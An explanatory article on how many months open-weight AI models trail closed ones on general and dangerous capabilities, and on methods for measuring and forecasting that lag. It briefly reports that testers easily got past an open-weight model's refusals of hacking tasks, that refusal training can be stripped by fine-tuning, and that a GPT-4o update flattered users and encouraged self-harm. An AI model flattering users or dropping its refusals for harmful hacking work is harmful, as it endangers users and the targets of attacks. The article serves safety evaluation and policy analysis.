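# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models on dangerous capabilities, and how to forecast when they catch up

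## Why the delay between closed and downloadable models matters

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training and determine what the model produces for any input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so every developer has to decide who gets the file.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface the developer controls, such as an app or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code. The important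 difference is between letting customers adjust a model on the developer's servers and giving them the weights. People often loosely call any model with downloadable weights "open source", but most such releases leave out the training code and data.

The best closed models have generally been more capable than the best open-weight ones. The closed frontier on a given date is the best score any closed model has reached by then, and the open-weight frontier is the best score any open-weight model has reached by then. A weaker release doesn't lower either frontier.

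Researchers take those scores from two kinds of measure. A capability index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the version that Bengio and colleagues plotted drew on 39 benchmarks. A hazardous-domain suite is narrower and tests skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as exploiting software or handling pathogens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the hacking suite run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It includes short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that require ten years in the field, and simulated networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. A model can do well on the index and poorly on the suite, or the reverse. AISI warns against drawing conclusions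 about other abilities from its cyber results.

Governments and companies care about scores mostly because of capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or government requires extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training real help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without a human.

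In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes current limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The company has in mind harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

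Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on the idea, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The wording of these policies keeps changing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since July (Anthropic, 2026), and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own. Forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold should therefore specify the policy version.

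### What a developer gives up by publishing

Most precautions on a closed model work because users can reach the model only through the developer. The developer can log requests and look for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, check who its customers are, and filter inputs and outputs. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes these controls, because users can then run the model themselves. The developer can still ship a filter with the weights, but users can switch it off.

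*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users. But copies people have already downloaded would remain on their machines, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

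One safeguard that remains when a model is downloaded is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a small amount of further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, and the testers easily got past those refusals without further training.

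Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, publishes weights itself and gives much the same account in a risk framework written with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with resources like a developer's own. According to the framework, these tiers interact, because once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user needs no skill beyond downloading it. But the largest models take substantial computing power to run or retrain, which the framework says concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors for now.

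They also argue that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models. A developer can assess a closed model with the monitoring and filters it will have in public use. For an open-weight model, the developer has to consider what the most capable outsider could do with the weights. If that is right, an open-weight model could become as dangerous as some closed model before it is equally capable, and a forecast based on when their scores match would put that date too late.

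The contrast between closed and downloadable models is less clear in practice. Users trick closed models into misbehaving too, and some have removed safeguards through paid fine-tuning services. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Some releases fall between closed and open. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this allows more time before the weights are public, but afterwards the developer is in the same position as any other that has published its weights.

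### What open weights are good for

Even so, publishing a model's weights can be worthwhile. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a specialised job or to a language that large companies neglect, and no provider can alter or retire it afterwards. Open-weight models are often cheap as well. AISI priced one long attempt at a simulated network attack at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The attempt used 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt came to an estimated $46 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

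Open weights also help researchers, including those who work on safety. Some of their methods require looking inside the model, which an API does not allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. AISI uses open weights for some of its work. Security teams can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without depending on a handful of suppliers.

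According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if their developers publish the weights, while others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if they stay closed. One way to decide individual cases is to consider marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that already exists. A model that only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere adds little, but Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions can accumulate over successive releases. An open-weight model may also trail the closed frontier by months and still be the first to offer some dangerous ability without safeguards, so comparing its scores with those of closed models isn't enough to determine how much risk it adds.

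### The lag as preparation time

If developers keep publishing weights, which they have good reasons to do, everyone else needs to know how long they have before a given ability arrives in downloadable form. AISI calls this interval a preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can see which abilities are coming and use the models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards.

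*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a simple economic reason to expect this delay. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more groups can reach any given level of capability. The biggest spenders can also get further with the same money, so they reach each new capability first and keep advancing while others catch up. The paper's economic model is simplified. It holds each group's spending constant and assumes that all groups benefit equally from better methods.

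*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by policy researcher Helen Toner, separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how fast the field is moving can watch a few huge systems at the frontier. A government worried about a novice attacking the power grid is dealing with a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year whatever happens at the frontier. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed to stop dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner compared this to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

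Toner instead proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, this could mean helping critical infrastructure operators rework their defences, or getting new capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, Toner mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

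Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, but societies can take decades to adapt to new technologies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites the rise and fall of pedestrian road collisions and of smoking in the United Kingdom, both of which took that long. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short to prepare in, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities may favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. For example, an excellent protein predictor may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. They also note that developers sometimes miss a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use, so preparation time is lost before anyone starts preparing.

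Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing weights, or forecasters can get better at predicting which abilities are coming and when.

### Two staircases

On a graph of score against date, each frontier is a staircase that stays flat until a model beats the record, then steps up. The open-weight staircase is below and to the right of the closed one.

On a chart of the best scores over time, the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines at a given score is the lag, or how long after a closed model an open-weight model reaches that score. The vertical distance on a given date is the score gap. For example, if a closed model first scores 150 on 1 February and an open-weight model first does so on 1 June, the lag at 150 is four months. If the best closed model has reached 158 by 1 June, the score gap on that date is 8 points.

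The scores are invented, but the gaps between them are close to real ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) instead measured the lag of individual models, and on 3 December put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

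If the closed frontier climbs at a steady rate, then

score gap ≈ points gained per month × lag in months.

Epoch AI's two averages imply that the closed frontier's score rises about 2 points a month. If that rate increased to 3 points a month while the lag stayed at four months, the score gap would grow to 12 points. Open-weight models would then be further behind in score but no further behind in time. The lag matters more for preparation because it determines how long defenders have to do their work. The score gap is a rough guide to how much better defenders' tools are than attackers' during that time.

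Forecasters want to know when open-weight models will reach the capability levels that only closed models have reached so far. One such level is OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

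The crudest forecast adds a lag to a start date. Adding the four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tests in July 2026 to a start date of 1 September gives January to April 2027. The start date, the lag and the end point are all open to question. OpenAI's announcement shows when the company made its judgement, but Astra may have had the ability earlier. AISI's figure compares open-weight models with closed models released before two others made large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, and AISI warns that the result does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat those jumps. OpenAI also relied partly on expert assessment, so no single score would establish that an open-weight model had caught up.

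## Computing the lag from two series of scores

To measure the lag, researchers need a scale and a matching rule. The scale gives every model, open or closed, a single score. The matching rule determines when closed models reached an open-weight model's current level, and researchers count the lag from that date. For the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, reasonable rules applied to the same scores give lags from five months to more than six, and overlooking one closed model raises the lag to more than eight.

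### Putting every model on one scale

The simplest scale is the percentage correct on one benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses this scale for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It measures how long open-weight models took to reach each of several accuracy levels after a closed model had.

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, though, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Testers also rarely run every old model on every new test, so two models released a couple of years apart may have no tests in common.

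Item response theory gets round this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. It began in education, as a way to compare students who had taken different exams. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, uses the simplest version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

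p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The more its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its probability of success gets to 100%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its charts so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. On a much harder task, where the weaker model succeeds about 1% of the time, the same 400 points raise the success rate only to about 9%.

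Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. We judge models by the tasks they solve and tasks by the models that solve them, which works because the tests overlap. If models A and B have never taken the same test but model C has taken both of theirs, C's results show how much harder one test is than the other, and therefore how A compares with B.

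CAISI fitted its general scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. It had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of a set of hacking challenges, so it used the method to estimate the model's score on the whole set from those results.

CAISI chose this model because it is simple and predicts results well, but it assumes that every task distinguishes strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI's charts also show the American and Chinese frontiers rather than the closed and open-weight ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, is a closed Chinese model, and a record score from a model like that would raise the Chinese line without moving the open-weight frontier.

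### How the ECI is built

The ECI uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is close to item response theory. It works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task, and it gives every benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

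The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well, but it is little use for comparing models far above or below it, which all score close to 100% or 0%.

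Epoch AI now fits all of this with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. The ECI is the mean of those values, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with it. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so the method doesn't force newer models to have higher ECIs.

A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so a new model may not have one for a while. When Epoch AI measured the lag in May 2026, its table listed DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, without a score. The missing score didn't affect the measured lag, because the model later scored below Kimi K2.6 and so would not have moved the open-weight frontier.

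The scale has two arbitrary fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that only differences between scores are meaningful. A 10-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but other measures of capability may not improve in step with the score. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still held, an 8-point gap would mean that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

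Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results. In the May table, Kimi K2.6 had 151.60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 157.73. By 1 September, their scores were 151.00 and 158.55. The gap had grown from 6.1 points to 7.6, though neither model had changed. Anyone computing a lag should take every score from the same version of the table.

A more basic problem is that one number may not adequately describe a model's abilities. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can be very capable in its field and still have a low ECI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so there is no single order of difficulty, and it tries estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. This is one reason a lag on the ECI can't stand in for a lag on hazardous-domain tests.

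### Rules for matching models

Let C(t) and O(t) be the closed and open-weight frontiers on date t. The lag on that date is

lag(t) = t − min{s : C(s) ≥ O(t)}.

The lag is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as high as today's best open-weight score. It depends only on which scores are higher, not by how much, so stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order of the models would not change the lag.

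Closed models improve in jumps, so there is seldom one with exactly the same score as the open-weight model. The formula counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which is usually somewhat better than the open-weight model, so the lag looks short. A stricter rule counts from the release of the last closed record-holder that the open-weight model has beaten. This makes the lag look long, because closed models passed the open-weight model's level some time after that release. The two rules therefore give a lower and an upper figure for the lag.

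Another approach divides the score gap by the slope of the closed frontier, which rearranges the earlier relation between gap and lag. Epoch AI fitted one straight line, rising 14 points a year, through 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that each set a record on release, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. A second line, through ten record-setting models without that training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises only 6 points a year. A 6-point gap therefore corresponds to a lag of a full year at the older pace and about five months at the newer one.

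CAISI usually compares models less formally, by naming an earlier American model with similar abilities. This is easy to understand, but "similar to" doesn't specify the rule for matching models. Epoch AI's rule allows for uncertainty in the scores and gives a noticeably shorter lag.

### Kimi K2.6 under each rule

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI of 151.60 made it the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's May table. The closed models that matter for the comparison are:

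| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |

The scores and dates are Epoch AI's, but the lags below are the author's arithmetic.

| Rule | Counting from | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First closed model at or above 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days (5.0 months) |
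| Last closed record-holder beaten | GPT-5 Pro | 195 days (6.4 months) |
| Score gap ÷ 14 points a year | 6.13 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.3 months |

GPT-5 Pro is easy to miss because it beat GPT-5 by only 0.21 points. Leaving it out would mean counting from GPT-5, which gives a lag of 256 days, or 8.4 months. Two other closed models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, also came out that November, but both scored just under 150 and set no record.

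The slope rule has a different weakness, which is that a new closed record can sharply increase its estimate of the lag. On 23 April, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The score gap grew from 6.13 points to 7.75, and the slope rule's lag grew from 5.3 months to 6.6. The lag by the other two rules grew by only three days, because the new record shows how far ahead the frontier is but doesn't change when closed models passed Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60.

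The 8.4-month figure is wrong for the lag computed here, but it correctly measures how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-5's level. Kimi K2.6, the first open-weight model in the table to score at least 150, came out 256 days after GPT-5. *How far behind are open models?* calls this the forward-looking gap, which runs from a closed model's release until an open-weight model catches up. The backward-looking gap runs from today's open-weight model back to the first closed model that reached its level. The same delay between two models can be either gap, depending on the date being described. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 is the forward-looking gap for September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and the backward-looking gap for January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 did.

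For a given score c, the forward-looking lag is

lag at c = min{t : O(t) ≥ c} − min{s : C(s) ≥ c}.

This is the more useful version for forecasting, because a capability threshold is a fixed level. But small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Open-weight models took 256 days to reach GPT-5's score and 195 days to reach GPT-5 Pro's, which was 0.21 points higher. The lag is also not yet known for the most recent levels. By 28 May 2026 no open-weight model in the table had reached Gemini 3 Pro's score, so the lag at that level was known only to be more than 191 days (a censored observation, in statistical terms). Leaving such cases out biases the average towards levels that open-weight models reached quickly.

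Calculating the lag also requires a convention for dating models. Epoch AI's table lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's o3 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Counting from the earlier date would add 117 days to any lag measured against o3. The release date is sensible for measuring when customers could use a model, but the developer may have had the capability for months by then.

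### Why the lag grows by a day each day

Between open-weight records, O(t) stays flat and the starting point for the count doesn't move, so the lag grows by one day every day. It drops when a better open-weight model comes out, which gives its graph a sawtooth shape. The formula for lag(t) gives the following for the period that Epoch AI studied (again the author's arithmetic).

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model at or above it | Lag |
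|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3 (147.27) | 260 days |
| 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 285 days |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 173 days |
| 19 April | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 255 days |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 153 days |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 191 days |

The measured lag fell from 8.4 months on 19 April to five months a day later, so a single day's figure is not a trend. Reports tend to appear just after a big open-weight release, when the lag is at its lowest. An average over several months is more informative.

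Averaging doesn't solve the problem of near-ties. Kimi K2.5 beat OpenAI's o3-pro by 0.09 points. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would have been matched with o3-pro instead of GPT-5, and its lag on release would have been 231 days instead of 173. The 90% interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145 to almost 155, so a difference of 0.09 points is meaningless. The first model to reach a given level has often been lucky in testing too. *How far behind are open models?* notes that this could favour closed models where testers run more of them.

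### How Epoch AI gets four months

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published Epoch AI's estimate on 29 May 2026. They averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May to deal with the sawtooth, and handled near-ties by checking whether the data were sufficient to distinguish the two models.

The second part uses the bootstrap. Epoch AI randomly draws a new set of benchmark scores from its full set. The new set is the same size, but some results appear more than once and others not at all. Epoch AI then refits the entire index to the new set, and repeats this many times. Each refit gives slightly different scores, and their spread shows how much the index depends on the particular results used. Epoch AI compares models within the same refit, so any shift shared by two models' scores cancels out.

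A closed model counts as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the refits. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the record-holder was a model that the best open-weight model had matched, and counts the days since then. The average lag is four months.

Five percent is a low threshold, since a closed model could come out ahead in 94 refits out of 100 and still count as matched. Kimi K2.6, for example, had a point score almost 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. But if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of refits, the count would start on 10 December 2025, the last day before GPT-5.2 Pro took the record, and the lag on release would be 131 days instead of 153. If it also beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.6 points ahead, in 5% of refits, the lag would be only 75 days.

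This rule can make sense for someone who wants to know whether a dangerous capability might already be available in downloadable form, since they should care about any open-weight model that could plausibly be level with a closed one. But an open-weight model with few benchmark results has a wide range of possible scores, which makes it easier to match with a better closed model. More testing could therefore lengthen its measured lag even if neither model changed.

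Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if an open-weight model had to have the higher point score. Applying the formula for lag(t) to the scores in its table, day by day, gives 213 days, or seven months. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the published scores. The same calculation gives an average score gap of 8.2 points, close to Epoch AI's figure of 8 (90% interval 7 to 11), so the underlying data seem to agree.

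The score gap suggests a similar lag. The closed frontier gains 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of nearly seven months. The interval of 7 to 11 points would correspond to a lag of six to about nine and a half months.

This also explains why Epoch AI's two headline numbers, the score gap and the four-month lag, together imply a rise of 2 points a month, although the fitted line rises only about 1.2. The score gap compares point scores, but the lag is the time until an open-weight model counts as level, when it is probably still somewhat behind. Going by the first five months of 2026, a forecaster who used four months as the wait for an equal score would expect open-weight models to catch up two or three months too early.

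## The lag on general capability, and whether it has narrowed since DeepSeek-R1

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and the one-year estimate began to look out of date. Figures published since then range from about two to ten months, and the people who compiled them disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing.

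The 16 months is how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-4's level, not how far Llama 3.1 trailed the best closed model when it was released. Epoch AI later rated Llama 3.1 on par on the ECI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until September 2024. Raschka, using a different index, puts it 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. Closed models had improved slowly after GPT-4, so an open-weight model that reached GPT-4's level was already close to the best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow pace to OpenAI's priorities, since it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. The lag had therefore been short at least once before R1.

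### What DeepSeek-R1 matched

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and Raschka gives the same figure for R1's lag. The full version of o1 had reached developers on 17 December, only 34 days before R1. By the end of January, an Epoch AI newsletter had described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

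Cloutier and colleagues estimate a longer lag. They tested models from each period on benchmarks that people cared about at the time, and scaled the results so that the best score was 100. On their reasoning benchmarks, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore took five weeks, four months or eight and a half months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models, depending on which version of o1 is the starting point and how close a match is required.

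Even the longest of these lags was an improvement. At the start of the previous period, Meta's Llama 2 70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on the equivalent scale. With R1, DeepSeek showed that another company could reproduce a new training method soon after OpenAI introduced it, and then release the resulting model openly.

The leading developers of open-weight models also changed. In the timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), most entries up to mid-2024 are from Meta and the French company Mistral. From R1 onwards, every entry is Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

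The gap has not narrowed steadily since R1, though. The same evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

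### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though its headline figure was three months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14, which Epoch AI compared to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI drew the two frontiers and averaged the time between them over all the ECI levels that both had reached. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, so it counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months. Epoch AI warned that the gap at the time was probably overstated, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough results for an ECI.

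Seven months later, Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged four months and 8 index points in early 2026. This doesn't show that the gap widened, because the two studies measured it differently. The first averaged over capability levels and the second over days, they used different rules for when an open model matches a closed one, and Epoch AI refitted the index between them. Four months is also well inside the first study's interval.

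Epoch AI has used the same index to compare countries. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag is again the time it took to match GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, released in April 2025.

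China's seven-month lag is twice the open-weight average, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because Llama 3.1, an American model, nearly closed the gap between open and closed models in July 2024 without shortening China's lag. The stricter rule for ties also lengthens China's lag. Epoch AI considers the two gaps very similar, and they have mostly coincided since 2025 because a Chinese company has usually held the open-weight record.

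### Growing, shrinking or flat

The researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026. They measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models at a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, for about 110 lags in all.

The current lag was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the growth is less likely to be an accident of one test.

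The obvious explanation for the difference is that developers train on public questions, or very similar ones, and that open-weight developers do it more. But private results also have problems. People who run private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the developers never see the questions, and some hosts use a slightly degraded copy of the model. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look better than they are. The researchers also audited the sources of the scores and found that a single independent tester had run every model in the same way on only six of the 17 benchmarks.

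yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the opposite trend. This tracker uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had beaten every open-weight model before them, and the tracker gives each one's lag on the day it came out. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 it was between two and three and a half months.

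This series is weakest at the beginning, because the index consists of benchmarks that are hard for today's models. Most older models score near the bottom, where their order is unreliable. The tracker leaves out one early model, Solar Mini, because the index placed it above others that were clearly stronger when it came out. On the ECI, by contrast, the lag did not fall from a ten-month peak. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, DeepSeek V3 scored higher than any closed model released before o1-mini, which gives a lag of 105 days, or 3.4 months (the author's arithmetic).

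Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lags on the same Intelligence Index and extended it to zero, which it reached on 3 December 2026. Dborin offered this half as a joke, then repeated the exercise for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag across them stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Most of the narrowing came from coding, where the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

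3 December has now passed. On that day, Raschka used another index from Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that the time has halved with every era. It was 8.5 months for reasoning and 4.8 months for agents, the latter measured from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

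Three eras are weak evidence that the lag has halved, and the choice of starting model affects the result. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and did better on their agent benchmarks, but they started the era with the Claude model because users found it more reliable. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is much smaller than a halving.

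Closed developers may also be holding their models back for longer to test them, which would shorten the measured lag. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They estimate an equivalent delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, counting up to the release of Fable 5.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

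DeepSeek published V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. According to yaroslavvb's tracker, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lag of 2.2 months, the shortest on record. In DeepSeek's own results, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's results show where the disagreement comes from. The averages for mathematics and science in this table are the author's arithmetic.

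| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three) | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Natural sciences (average of two) | 82% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
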